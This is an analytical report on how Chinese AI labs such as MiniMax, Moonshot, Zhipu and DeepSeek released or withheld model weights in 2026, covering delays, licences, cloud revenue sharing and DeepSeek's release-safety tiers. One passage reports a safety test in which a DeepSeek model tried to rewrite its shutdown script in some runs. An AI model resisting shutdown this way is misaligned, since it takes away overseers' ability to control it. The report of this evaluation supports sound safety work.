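| Moonshot | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Public | – |

Qwen4-Max is the best evidence for the view. Alibaba had published the previous Max model and could see the results before it chose not to publish this one. According to *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026), a Korean summary of the launch post, Alibaba did not mention weights for the Max model there or give a date when they might appear. This is a firmer closure than MiniMax's in March, which VentureBeat qualified with "for now".

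Closing the model has not let Alibaba charge more for it. Qwen4-Max costs $1.50 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens, a quarter less than Qwen3.8-Max cost at launch. Some of the cut may reflect a more efficient design, since the new model uses 71 billion parameters per token instead of 95 billion. But customers can also switch to other Chinese models, including open ones, which limits what any one company gains by withholding its weights.

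It is also doubtful that Qwen4-Max is China's best model. It came first in only four of the 16 tests that Alibaba published, and on Terminal-Bench 4.0 it scored 48.5 against 67.2 for Kimi K3.1, although Alibaba announced that Qwen4-Max had beaten Kimi K3.1 Pro on coding benchmarks. A company that can afford the necessary servers can still run one of the strongest Chinese models itself.

GLM-5.4 is weaker evidence, because when the model came out on 23 November, Zhipu wrote that it planned to publish the weights "after completing necessary safety hardening" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *GLM-5.4*). The next day, the headline of Europa Press' *La firma china Z.ai lanza su nuevo modelo GLM-5.4* (2026) included "con los pesos cerrados" (with closed weights), which was accurate but could mislead in the same way as CIW's.

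Zhipu is opening access to GLM-5.4 in stages. At first, only subscribers to its coding service could use the model. 第一财经's *智谱：GLM-5.4向GLM Coding Plan全量用户开放* (2026), a Chinese business news item, reported that the API would follow after a safety evaluation, and the weights later. The API opened on 2 December at the previous model's price, according to IT之家's *GLM-5.4 API 上线智谱开放平台，价格与上代模型一致* (2026). Zhipu has set no date for releasing the weights, but the model is only 12 days old, and Zhipu kept a less specific promise about GLM-5-Turbo within weeks.

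If Zhipu and MiniMax publish as expected, Alibaba will be the only one of the four whose newest flagship is closed, as it was for most of the year before August. Zhipu has also announced that a "significantly larger" model will follow soon, but has not said whether anyone will be able to download it.

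## The view that the weights were only delayed

Another reading of the M2.7 episode is that MiniMax keeps itself the only seller of each new model for a few weeks, while interest is highest, and then publishes the weights. On this view, CIW's article in early April was badly timed, because it described a temporary state as a change of strategy. If this is right, MiniMax will release the weights of every important model soon after launch. It has launched at least three language models since M2.7, which can be used to test this prediction.

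### What a head start is worth

Until the weights are public, customers can buy the model only from MiniMax or from companies it has an arrangement with. For M2.7, this gave MiniMax an advantage more in sales volume than in price, because most outside hosts later charged the same as MiniMax.

A rough estimate of its size assumes that outside hosts take half of the business as soon as they have the weights, and that demand is the same every day. M2.7 was MiniMax's newest main model for 75 days, until M3 replaced it on 1 June.

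- With immediate release, MiniMax would have kept half of the demand for 75 days, equal to 37.5 full days of sales.
- By waiting 25 days, it kept all of the demand for those days and half of it for the other 50, equal to 50 full days.

On these assumptions, the delay raised MiniMax's sales of M2.7 by a third. M3 was the flagship for 185 days, and MiniMax withheld its weights for 11 of them. By the same calculation, that delay raised M3's sales by only 6%. Demand often peaks at launch, so the real gains may have been larger.

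MiniMax could not meet demand for M2.7, though, and had to limit requests at busy times. It therefore had little to gain by preventing other companies from selling access to the model.

The interval also gives a company time to find faults while it can still fix them for all its customers at once by correcting the hosted model. Paying customers are likely to try things that the company's own testers did not think of. After people have downloaded the weights, MiniMax can publish a better version, but it can't replace their copies, and some hosts will keep running the old one. It is not known whether MiniMax changed anything in M2.7 between March and April.

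Developers may also need the time to prepare hosting software. Many hosts run open models with programs such as vLLM and SGLang, which need code for each model's design. If that code is missing or faulty when the weights come out, early users get errors or poor answers and may blame the model. Ryan Lee complained about this kind of damage to MiniMax's name in April. When MiniMax published M3.1 Flash in October, it included instructions for both programs, according to TechNode's *MiniMax releases open weights for 428-billion-parameter M3.1 Flash model* (2026).

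### What the wait costs

In March, MiniMax had not said when it would release the weights, so a company that ran M2.5 on its own servers could not tell whether to wait for M2.7, pay for the API or switch to another model. MiniMax could have removed most of that uncertainty by giving a date, even a late one.

MiniMax also lost some free help. Outside hosts could have served the customers whose requests it was limiting, and hobbyists could have started on quantized and fine-tuned versions while the model was still new. M2.7 remained the company's newest main model for only 50 days after the weights came out.

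Meanwhile, MiniMax's competitor Zhipu released the weights of GLM-5.1 five days before M2.7's came out, and CnTechPost cited both releases as signs of growing competition between Chinese companies. GLM-5.1 improved on a model that had already matched M2.7, so a company with enough hardware no longer had much reason to wait for MiniMax. But GLM-5.1 was too large for a server that could barely hold M2.7.

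GLM-5.1 probably did not cause MiniMax to release M2.7's weights, because reports that the weights would be released date from about 22 March. It may have affected the timing, since Zhipu would have gained more of the users who insist on having the weights with each week of delay.

The 25-day delay seems to have done modest lasting damage. People still downloaded M2.7 in large numbers, and the angriest complaints on its page were about the licence rather than the delay.

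### The record from M2.5 to M4

| Model | On sale (2026) | Weights public | Gap in days | What MiniMax said about the wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M2.5 | 12 February | 12 or 13 February | 0 or 1 | – |
| M2.7 | 18 March | 12 April | 25 | Nothing in the launch post |
| M3 | 1 June | 12 June | 11 | "~10 Days" |
| M3.1 Flash | 19 October | 23 October | 4 | – |
| M4 | 3 December | Pending | 2 so far | Weeks, after safety evaluations |

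MiniMax handled M3 much better than M2.7. It began selling the model on 1 June through its API, its Token Plan subscription and its coding product, MiniMax Code. It told users to expect the weights in about ten days and released them one day late.

In the launch post, MiniMax calls M3 the "first and only open-weight model" to combine strong coding, a million-token context, and image and video input. That wasn't yet true on 1 June. The post includes a chart whose file name is dated 19 June, so MiniMax may have edited the sentence later. The page's summary for search engines still uses the future tense (M3 "will be the only open-source one in this class"). Either way, MiniMax was now telling customers that the weights would follow, which it had not done in M2.7's launch post.

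M3.1 Flash, which has 428 billion parameters and uses 23 billion per token, came out in October, and MiniMax released its weights four days later. The gap between a model's launch and the release of its weights has shrunk with each model since M2.7, but three models are too few to establish a trend. M3.1 Flash was also a faster variant, which MiniMax had less reason to protect than a new flagship.

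The need to prepare hosting software does not explain these gaps well. M2.7's weights took the longest to be released, even though its design was nearly the same as that of M2.5, which the software could already run. M3 needed far more preparation because it had a new attention mechanism and accepted images and video, yet MiniMax released its weights in less than half the time.

The length of M2.7's delay is easier to explain if MiniMax had not yet decided what to do. The internal disagreement that Lee described in April is also hard to reconcile with a planned period of exclusive sales. The delay view is right about the outcome for M2.7, but MiniMax probably adopted such a plan only afterwards. Its behaviour from M3 onwards is consistent with the view.

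Other companies have had similar delays. Alibaba published the weights of Qwen3.8-Max nine days after launching it. Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 October and promised the weights by 4 November, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). Those weights are now public. Customers can plan around a wait of a week or two if the company announces it.

The delay view does not fit GLM-5-Turbo or MiMo-V2-Pro, since Zhipu and Xiaomi published newer models instead. Most customers probably preferred the newer models, but a company that built its product around GLM-5-Turbo and wants to run that exact model itself still can't.

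### M4 and the promise to stay open

Ryan Lee said in July that MiniMax would keep releasing frontier open-weight models. The same month, *MiniMax plans China's biggest AI model, and will open-source it* (Constantin, 2026) cited a report from the technology news site The Information about a 2.7-trillion-parameter model known inside the company as M3 Pro. Two people familiar with the work said MiniMax aimed to open-source it, possibly as early as the third quarter.

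This was almost certainly M4, which has 2.74 trillion parameters. If so, MiniMax already intended, nearly five months before the launch, to publish the weights, and withholding them would be a change of plan. The launch came two months after the end of the third quarter, so MiniMax's schedules for this model should be read with some caution.

M4 is a better test of Lee's promise than M3.1 Flash was, because it is the company's most capable public model and cost far more to develop than a variant would. MiniMax places it at the frontier of "both Chinese and open-source models" in the launch post. 凤凰网 reported on 5 December that Artificial Analysis lists M4 as a closed-weight model for now.

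This time MiniMax has explained the wait, saying it will publish M4's weights after internal and third-party safety evaluations that it hopes to complete within weeks, according to TechNode's *MiniMax launches M4 flagship model with million-token context and domestic chip support* (2026). It has set no release date, and its public repository for M4 contains only a technical report and a notice that the weights are coming. MiniMax has not published a licence, so businesses can't yet tell whether they will be free to use the model. Until the weights are out, nobody else can check MiniMax's figures for how efficiently M4 runs.

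### Safety conditions on weights

A company can have a safety reason to sell access to a model while withholding its weights. On its own servers, it can screen requests, block accounts and update its filters. Those controls don't apply to people who download the weights and run the model themselves, and they can also train it further to remove some of its refusals.

ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports a recent test of a DeepSeek model by Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation. The model tried to rewrite the script meant to shut it down in 40% of test runs without the provider's safeguards and in 12% with them. A company that looked only at the service with safeguards would therefore have underestimated the risk of publishing the weights.

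On 3 December, about a week after that evaluation, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on such risks. It covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control over AI. DeepSeek approves models separately for its online service and for open release, so a model that passes for one may fail for the other. It tests every candidate for open release without the service's safeguards, as TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) explains.

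DeepSeek then places the model in one of three tiers for each kind of risk. The Chinese journalist 程 (2026) details the conditions in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*.

| Tier | The model's ability in a risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Ordinary safety evaluation |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier models | Analysis against DeepSeek's red lines, strict safeguards, and approval by its ethics committee |
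| L3 | At or above the frontier models | The analysis must also show a sufficient safety margin below the red lines, which DeepSeek records internally |

The red lines are limits on the harm a model could make possible, and DeepSeek based them on a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. At L2, DeepSeek prefers safeguards that still work after release and considers releasing the model in stages. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data is one such safeguard, because a downloader would have to find the material and train the model on it.

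The policy is less restrictive than some headlines suggested. DeepSeek restated its commitment to open weights at the start of the document, and the strictest rule applies only where a model equals the world's best at something dangerous. A new DeepSeek flagship could well fall into L2 in some areas, since it might beat every open model there without reaching the frontier. DeepSeek could still publish it with the committee's approval.

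These terms may not last. 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), a Chinese news report, noted on 4 December that the document had disappeared from DeepSeek's website. DeepSeek may be correcting the document or may have reconsidered the terms.

MiniMax's conditions for M4 are much vaguer. News coverage of its plan names neither the outside evaluators nor a standard the model must meet. MiniMax has already weakened some of M4's cybersecurity abilities. According to a software directory's entry on the launch, MiniMax will offer a separate Cyber edition only to approved security research institutions. Even if the ordinary version becomes public within weeks, MiniMax may never publish the Cyber edition's weights.

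### What could make a delay permanent

DeepSeek's tiers would not hold a model back permanently, because they depend on what other companies have released. A model that matches the frontier today will fall below it when OpenAI or Anthropic releases something better, and would then drop from L3 to L2 if DeepSeek graded it again. Releases by other Chinese companies can also lower a model's tier. If Moonshot publishes a model that finds software flaws better than DeepSeek's does, DeepSeek's model drops to L1 in that area, so the least cautious company would loosen the restrictions on the others' models.

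The red lines, by contrast, do not move when competitors release better models. If a model's remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can pause the release, switch to another version or remove the dangerous abilities, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026). A pause becomes permanent if no sufficiently safe version is worth releasing. This is most likely with hacking, because a model that is good at finding and fixing software bugs is also good at finding bugs to exploit.

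Moonshot's experience suggests that companies can partly separate coding skill from hacking skill. It removed material about cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training and kept general coding material. On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the precautions. K3.1 Pro still scored higher than its predecessor, so the filtering slowed the growth in hacking ability but didn't stop it. If each generation improves this much despite the filtering, Moonshot may eventually have to choose between publishing its best model and keeping its stated aim of not extending "the absolute frontier of cyber capability" with open weights.

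A delay can also become permanent through neglect. 快科技's *开源AI第一 新版MiniMax M4.1已在路上* (2026), a Chinese technology news item, guesses that MiniMax will launch M4.1 before Chinese New Year in February. If the evaluations of M4 were still unfinished by then, MiniMax might prefer to spend the effort on the new model. It could publish M4.1 instead, as Zhipu and Xiaomi did with their newer models in April. If it delayed M4.1 as well, customers would always be waiting for the next release, and delayed models would be little different from closed ones.

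Governments could also stop a release. In October China proposed export controls that would ban the export of AI technology for generating malware and restrict tools that use AI to find vulnerabilities. AsiaOne does not report how the draft would treat a general-purpose model with such abilities. But because anyone abroad can download published weights, a broad reading of the rules could keep a strong coding model inside China.

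Outsiders will find it hard to tell a real safety problem from a commercial excuse. DeepSeek's ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from its management, safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and it invites outside experts only when it sees a need. In *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, 刘 (2026) questions whether companies will keep voluntary commitments that conflict with their business interests. The usual worry is that a company will publish something dangerous to gain users, but a company that earns more from a closed model has an incentive to keep judging its weights unsafe to release.

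Selling M4 through an API during the evaluations is not in itself a sign of bad faith, since MiniMax can filter a service but not a download. Whether it publishes the results would be better evidence. If MiniMax named the evaluators and described the problem they had found, others could judge whether the problem justified the wait. If M4.1 went on sale while M4's evaluations were still "weeks" from completion, the safety explanation would be much less believable.

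MiniMax will probably never consider releasing some of its models. In November it described research with a model that it keeps for internal use only. This model doesn't count against the view that the weights were only delayed, because that view was always about the models MiniMax sells. But a complete account of the company's openness would have to include the internal model.

### How far open models trail closed ones

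If Chinese companies were giving up on open release, the best downloadable models would eventually fall further behind the closed ones. Artificial Analysis's index roughly measures the gap. 快科技 notes that Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights are public, scores 47 and Claude Opus 5.5 scores 59.

MiniMax gained 28 points on the same index in the six months between M3 and M4. One company can therefore gain more than the 12-point gap in a single generation, though the closed models will also have improved by then.

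Models can differ more in particular skills than in their overall scores. If more companies weaken their models' hacking abilities before publishing them, as Moonshot did, open models may fall behind in cybersecurity while keeping up in ordinary programming. 观察者网 reports that Alibaba and Tencent have recently announced such measures too.

Artificial Analysis has changed its tests since the spring, so the December scores can't show whether the gap has grown or shrunk. But eight months after CIW's article, anyone could still download a Chinese model that scored about four-fifths as high as Opus 5.5, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that China's open-source era was ending.

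The gap has a serious weakness as a measure of openness, though, because one company can keep it small. M4 has the same index score as Kimi K3.1 Pro, so MiniMax could withhold M4's weights permanently without widening the gap. Alibaba's decision to close Qwen4-Max probably didn't affect the gap either. If Moonshot had also kept its model closed, the best downloadable model would probably have been weaker and the gap wider.

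The gap between open and closed models also depends on what American companies do. Anthropic has postponed the start of training for its next model from November to January, citing safety. If closed models improve more slowly as a result, open ones will catch up somewhat, even if no Chinese company becomes more willing to release weights.

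## The view that commercial use is being priced

On a third reading of the M2.7 episode, the licence matters more than the delay. Chinese companies, on this view, will keep publishing weights but use licences to make some businesses pay for them. M2.7 fits this view because MiniMax published the weights in April and required every commercial user to ask permission. But MiniMax was still changing those terms in the last hours before the release, so the licences that it and its rivals wrote later in 2026 are a better test.

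### Who earns the money from a downloadable model

When a customer uses an open-weight model through a hosting provider, the provider collects the payment and owes the model's maker nothing unless a licence or contract requires it. Epoch AI, an American research institute, found that DeepSeek received only about 8% of what customers spent on its models through OpenRouter, according to *Дар всему человечеству* (Lee, 2026), a Russian translation of a South China Morning Post article.

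Epoch AI also tracked GLM-5.3-Flash, which Zhipu released in August. A day after the weights came out, 12 companies were selling access to the model on OpenRouter. Twenty days later there were 26, and eight of them charged less than Zhipu. Total use of the model had risen by 17%, but Zhipu's share had dropped from 88% to 22%, so Zhipu was processing about 70% fewer tokens than at the start.

OpenRouter's figures probably overstate the problem, because its customers can easily compare and switch hosts, and the figures leave out companies that buy directly from DeepSeek or Zhipu. DeepSeek lost most of its sales on OpenRouter, yet its annualised revenue reached $1 billion in September, according to Sacra, a firm that researches private companies.

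Competition from hosts can also keep prices close to the cost of running the servers. According to Lee, Zhipu kept 24.6% of its API revenue after direct costs (its gross margin) in the first half of 2026. The Russian text calls this growth in gross profit, but the figures make sense only as margins. Epoch AI put Anthropic's margin on Claude Opus 4.8, a closed model, at 85%. However, open weights don't always mean thin margins. DeepSeek earned 70% to 80% on open models because they are cheap to run.

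### The licences of M3, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3-Flash

| | MiniMax M3 | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.3-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights published | 12 June | 27 July | Late August |
| Who needs the maker's agreement | Businesses whose products that use M3 earn over $20 million a year | Companies that sell access to models, if they and their affiliates earn over $20 million in any 12 months | Nobody |
| Who must display the model's name | All commercial users | Products with over 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue | Nobody |
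| Other duties for small businesses | One email to MiniMax | None | None |
| Listed prohibited uses | Five, including any military purpose | None | None |

All three licences also require anyone who passes the model on to include the copyright notice.

M3's licence, which MiniMax posted on Hugging Face, keeps much of M2.7's wording, including the definition of commercial use and the list of prohibited uses. The main change is that smaller businesses no longer have to wait for permission. A start-up that writes an accounting program with M3 has to do at most two things, which are to display "Built with MiniMax M3" and send a notice.

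Users welcomed the change, and one on Hugging Face thanked Ryan Lee for a "vastly improved, community-friendly license". Another objected that the definition of commercial use was still ambiguous. The license's opening sentence still grants rights only for "non-commercial purposes", so small businesses have to infer their permission from a later clause. NVIDIA describes M3 as "ready for non-commercial use", although that may reflect the terms of its own trial service.

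The new terms fit poorly with Lee's explanation for M2.7's licence, that careless hosts were damaging MiniMax's reputation. A host that earns less than $20 million from M3 needs no approval, and it has to display MiniMax's name however badly it runs the model. MiniMax may have given up control over small hosts because of the backlash in April. It may also have cared more about revenue from large customers all along.

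Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3, also on Hugging Face, by contrast starts from a broad right to use, change and sell the model "without restriction". It then singles out "Model as a Service", which it defines as giving others access to a model in a way that lets them control the inputs, parameters or training data. The definition excludes products with the model built into particular features, as well as services that only forward requests to another host. A marketplace that only forwards requests would therefore not need an agreement, but the hosts behind it might.

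The licence's $20 million threshold counts all revenue of the company and its affiliates, so a large cloud provider can't avoid the clause by hosting K3 through a small subsidiary. *免费的代价* (AGI-Signal, 2026), an analysis on the Chinese business site TMTPost, at one point wrongly describes the threshold as $20 million of revenue from hosting. Interconnected, a blog that covers Chinese technology, called the figure "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it.

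Moonshot also stopped using the "modified MIT" label, as Willison noted. K3 has open weights, but the restriction on hosts means it isn't open source. One user on Hugging Face wrote that it wasn't even open weights but "a licensable model".

Zhipu announced in *Introducing GLM-5.3-Flash* that the model was available under the MIT licence. A hosting company of any size can therefore sell access to it without asking Zhipu's permission or sharing the revenue.

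The larger GLM-5.3 has a stricter licence. According to noze's *GLM-5.3*, companies that host it and earn over $10 billion in any 12 months must first pass a security review by Zhipu, which decides what the review covers. Zhipu's definition of a hosting business closely follows the one Moonshot published a month earlier. The clause does not mention a fee, but it gives Zhipu some leverage over Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which all earn far more than that.

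### One company under all three

Suppose a software company earns $28 million a year from an accounting program and wants to add an assistant that answers questions about a customer's books. It later considers selling developers API access to the model behind the assistant, which would bring in another $1 million.

| Planned use | M3 | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.3-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant inside the accounting program | MiniMax's written permission and a credit | No agreement or credit | No agreement or credit |
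| API for developers, as the only use of the model | A credit and one email | Agreement with Moonshot | No agreement or credit |

Under M3's licence, the company needs permission for the assistant because the program earns more than $20 million, however little the assistant contributes to those sales. If the company used M3 only for the API, it would be well under the threshold.

K3's licence treats the two plans the opposite way. The assistant is a feature of an end-user product, so it does not count as hosting. The program's $28 million a year is about $2.3 million a month, which is too little to require displaying "Kimi K3". The API does count as hosting, and the company as a whole earns more than $20 million. If the company added the small API, it would therefore need an agreement before using K3 for "any commercial purpose", including the assistant.

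MiniMax and Moonshot chose the same sum, but they would ask this company to negotiate over opposite products. MiniMax's terms apply to any business that succeeds with M3, while Moonshot's are aimed at companies that compete with its API.

Neither licence sets a price. AGI-Signal points out that passing K3's threshold requires negotiation but does not automatically entitle Moonshot to a percentage.

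### Paid weights and the talks with American clouds

In July 2026 Goldman Sachs forecast that Chinese developers might start charging cloud platforms to host their open-weight models, an arrangement it called "paid weights". Dina (2026), in *China's open AI models may start charging, Goldman says*, reported the forecast on 28 July and named Moonshot and Zhipu as likely candidates. Goldman reasoned that both companies had models close to the best American ones and many users abroad, but earned almost nothing when others hosted their models. Charging the hosts would bring in money without closing the models.

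Dina wrote that K3 came with open-source terms and that anyone could host it for free. This was already out of date, because the licence Moonshot had published with K3's weights the day before allowed it to demand payment from large hosts. When the forecast was in the news, it was not yet clear that any would pay.

On 26 August, Reuters' *China's Moonshot in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over K3 revenue sharing* reported that Moonshot wanted up to 30% of the three companies' revenue from K3-related services. Its three unnamed sources said the talks were at an early stage. Moonshot had already signed similar revenue-sharing agreements with some smaller cloud platforms, and Alibaba was seeking such agreements with major users of its new open model.

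A company with costs like Zhipu's might earn more from a 30% share of Amazon's sales than from selling the service itself. If a customer spent $100 on K3 at Amazon, Moonshot would receive up to $30 and Amazon would pay for the servers. At Zhipu's margin, $100 of sales through a company's own API leaves less than $25 after the cost of providing the service. DeepSeek has much higher margins, so it would earn less from such a share than from its own sales.

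The two sides also had to agree on what to count. Reuters listed the revenue split, access to data and the auditing of token use as unresolved. AGI-Signal explains why such an agreement is harder to reach with a large cloud company than with a small host. K3 may be one item in a contract worth tens of millions of dollars that also includes discounts, reserved capacity and other AI products. Moonshot needs usage records to check its share, but the cloud company has to protect its customers' data.

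At least one of these negotiations has since succeeded. Amazon added K3 to Bedrock, its AI model service, and *Kimi与海外云厂商分成模式正式落地* (吕, 2026) reported on 21 September that revenue sharing had taken effect. Payments depend on how much customers use the model. Alibaba's cloud business has a similar arrangement with Moonshot. The percentages do not appear to be public, so it is unclear whether Moonshot got anything close to 30%.

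TMTPost's *亚马逊官宣接入Kimi K3，Kimi与海外云厂商分成模式正式落地* called this the first time a Chinese AI company had supplied the world's three largest clouds on such terms. That is an overstatement, because the article named only Amazon as having added K3, and no agreement with Microsoft or Google has been confirmed.

Zhipu followed in early October, when Amazon added GLM-5.3 to Bedrock. According to Lee, a Chinese business newspaper reported that Zhipu would receive a share of the revenue there too. Goldman Sachs's forecast has therefore come true for both companies it named, at least with one large customer, but it is too early to know how much they will earn.

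The American deals also carry a political risk. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that he might add Moonshot to a trade blacklist, and officials have accused the company of copying from Anthropic's Fable model and acquiring Nvidia chips illegally. Moonshot denies that copying explains K3's performance. A blacklisting could stop American cloud companies from paying Moonshot, but copies of K3 already downloaded would still work.

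### H3 and the excluded countries

MiniMax applied a similar threshold to its video model H3 but excluded the European Union, the United Kingdom, South Korea and the United States. According to Atlas Cloud's guide to the agreement, *MiniMax H3 Commercial Use License*, the exclusion is in section I.5 and section V.4 extends it to the model's output. A studio that makes an advertisement with its own copy of H3 in Singapore is therefore not allowed to show the advertisement in Berlin.

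Atlas Cloud sells API access to H3, so it benefits if customers worry about running the model themselves. But it quotes MiniMax's developer relations lead, who confirmed the "regional carve-out" and attributed it to a copyright case with Hollywood studios. Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery sued MiniMax over its Hailuo video service in September 2025, and a judge refused to dismiss the case in May 2026.

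The exclusion is therefore mainly a legal precaution. It does not apply to MiniMax's API, which is available worldwide and where MiniMax can filter out requests for protected characters. Companies in the excluded countries can also apply to use the weights. MiniMax's developer relations lead said that applicants would get access automatically, which makes the ban less severe in practice.

The commercial terms are closer to M3's. A company whose products that use H3 earn over $20 million a year needs written authorisation, and commercial products must display the model's name. For companies that want to pay, Comfy's *MiniMax commercial licensing* (2026) offers licences for H3 and for MiniMax's audio and music models. Comfy, which describes itself as the only official reseller, has two tiers:

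- Professional is a fixed monthly price for up to 10 users. It covers distilled versions, which are models trained to imitate a larger or slower one at lower cost.
- Enterprise is an annual contract with no limit on users, and includes the undistilled weights.

This is the most direct example of MiniMax charging for commercial use, though Comfy does not publish its prices. Neither tier lets the buyer sell access to the models, so a hosting provider would still have to negotiate with MiniMax.

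Comfy writes that anyone who runs MiniMax's models locally for commercial work needs a licence. This is broader than the terms Atlas Cloud quotes for H3. It also conflicts with Comfy's description of MiniMax Music 3, according to which companies with yearly revenue below $20 million may use that model commercially for free. It may help a small studio to read the model's own licence before paying.

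### A model made to order for Saudi Arabia

MiniMax can also earn money from an open model by adapting it for a customer. On 3 September HUMAIN, an AI company set up by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, released an Arabic language model called humain-m3. HUMAIN's announcement, which AGI-Signal quotes, describes the model as "commissioned by HUMAIN and delivered by MiniMax".

The new model starts from M3's weights and came out three months after M3. *Saudi firm launches LLM based on Chinese AI model* (Liu, 2026) reports that it has 428 billion parameters and was trained further on more than a trillion tokens of Arabic text. HUMAIN measured its average score on seven public Arabic tests at 89.37%, according to *MiniMax M3“入籍”沙特* (硅星人Pro, 2026). That was about nine points higher than M3 and about two points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.

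Having the weights lets Saudi Arabia keep the model under its own control, and other governments may want the same after the interruption to Claude Fable 5 in June. The Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, counted 184 government-backed projects in 67 countries to build national AI capabilities, according to 硅星人Pro. The number that train a local model from open weights had more than doubled since the end of 2024. Still, few governments have as much money to spend as Saudi Arabia, and Al-Monitor's *Saudi Arabia taps China's MiniMax for Arabic AI model* (2026) notes that the kingdom is also pursuing major partnerships with American technology companies.

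The commission does not prove that open weights pay for themselves. MiniMax could have delivered the weights of a closed model to HUMAIN under a private contract. Publishing M3 probably helped, because HUMAIN could test the model before ordering. MiniMax's fee does not appear to be public. Investors reacted cautiously. Yicai Global's *Saudi Tech Firm Launches World’s First Arabic LLM Built on China’s MiniMax-M3* (2026) reports that MiniMax's shares rose by up to 11.3% the next morning but closed only 1.8% higher.

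HUMAIN also plans to release humain-m3's weights, according to 硅星人Pro. If it does, other hosts may be able to sell access to the Arabic model, depending on its licence. MiniMax has less to lose from this than from free copies of M3, because HUMAIN paid for the work.

### Limits on what licences can earn

These licences would be difficult to enforce against hosts abroad. MiniMax or Moonshot would have to find the host, establish how much it earned and perhaps sue it in a foreign court. The M3 and K3 licences don't specify a governing law or court, while the H3 licence specifies Hong Kong. M3's threshold is especially hard to check because outsiders rarely know how much a single product earns.

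The terms are easier to enforce against large cloud companies. Amazon can't hide that it sells K3, and its corporate customers expect it to have the necessary rights. Analysts cited by Reuters expect few customers to run K3 themselves, because it needs so much hardware. Most of the money from such a model is therefore likely to pass through hosts, and Moonshot could earn a lot from a few large agreements even if many small hosts ignored the licence.

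Competition from models with permissive licences is harder to avoid. A host that doesn't want to share its revenue can promote GLM-5.3-Flash instead of K3, which limits what Moonshot can charge. On 2 September noze counted about 441,000 downloads of GLM-5.3-Flash and 94,000 of GLM-5.3. But licensing probably explains little of that difference, since Flash has fewer than half as many parameters and the extra clause in GLM-5.3's licence affects only a few giant companies.

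Amazon's agreement with Moonshot suggests that a host will pay for a model if enough of its customers want it. MiniMax has not announced a comparable deal for M3, although the model was one of the three most used on OpenRouter soon after its release, according to AGI-Signal. Hosts may not pay for even a widely used model if they can offer customers a similar one for less.

Zhipu's results suggest that a company can grow quickly without charging hosts. Zhipu released GLM-5 under the MIT licence in February, and in the first half of the year its API business brought in 825 million yuan, or 86.5% of its revenue. AGI-Signal argues that a permissive licence is cheap advertising, because developers who get used to Zhipu's models elsewhere may later buy directly from Zhipu.

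Epoch AI's figures for GLM-5.3-Flash give some reason to doubt this. Use of the model grew after the release, but Zhipu's own sales volume on OpenRouter fell sharply. Some of those users may later buy the larger GLM-5.3 from Zhipu, though no public figures show this. Zhipu set stricter terms for GLM-5.3 than the MIT licence and reportedly receives a share of Amazon's revenue from it.

MiniMax will face the same choices for M4. Few customers could run it on their own hardware, so a clause like Moonshot's, aimed at hosts, would cover most of its commercial use. It would also spare software companies the uncertainty that M2.7's licence caused. But if Zhipu offered a comparable model under the MIT licence, hosts would have less reason to accept MiniMax's terms.

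## What the share price and accounts show

All three readings of the M2.7 episode assume that MiniMax was under pressure to earn more from its models. CIW attributed that pressure to the company's new shareholders and pointed to a 475% rise in the share price. The shares have since lost almost all of that gain, and MiniMax has published results for 2025 and the first half of 2026. The accounts confirm that the company was losing a lot of money, but they give little reason to blame open weights for the losses.

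### The listing and the 475% figure

MiniMax listed in Hong Kong on 9 January 2026. It sold shares at HK$165 each, the top of its marketed range, and raised HK$4.8 billion (about $620 million). Individual investors applied for more than 1,830 times the shares available, according to Bloomberg's *MiniMax jumps 91% in Hong Kong debut after $619m IPO* (2026). The shares closed at HK$345 that day, up 109%, according to *MiniMax share price doubles on Hong Kong debut* (2026) by RTHK, Hong Kong's public broadcaster. Zhipu had gained only about 13% on its first day, according to *MiniMax Soars in Hong Kong Debut* on the news aggregator Particle.news.

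CIW's figure compares the offer price with the price in early April, which was HK$949.50:

- From the offer price: 949.50 ÷ 165 = 5.75, a rise of 475%.
- From the first day's close: 949.50 ÷ 345 = 2.75, a rise of 175%.

Only investors who received shares in the offering made the larger gain. The price had more than doubled by the end of the first day of trading, over two months before M2.7 went on sale.

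CIW also divided the company's $38 billion market value by its 2025 revenue of $79 million, which gives a ratio of about 480. Investors were evidently paying for future growth. Analysts expected revenue to reach $5.8 billion by 2030, according to S&P Global (2026), and the market value was between six and seven times that.

Less than 6% of MiniMax's shares could be traded before July, according to a bullish column on TMTPost. Trading in shares worth at most about $2.3 billion therefore set the market value of the whole company, and fairly modest buying or selling could change it a lot.

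### Did investors react to the weights?

The June price below is the reported market value divided by the number of shares. The 2 December price is calculated from later percentage changes.

| Date in 2026 | Share price (HK$) | Change from offer price | Weights of MiniMax's newest main language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 January, close | 345 | +109% | Public (M2.1) |
| 10 March, close | 1,220 | +639% | Public (M2.5) |
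| Early April | 949.50 | +475% | Withheld (M2.7) |
| 2 June | about 840 | +409% | Pending (M3) |
| 9 July, range during the day | 312.60 to 397.40 | +89% to +141% | Public (M3) |
| 27 August, midday | 314 | +90% | Public (M3) |
| 2 December, close | about 111 | −33% | Public (M3) |
| 7 December, midday | 175.20 | +6% | Pending (M4) |

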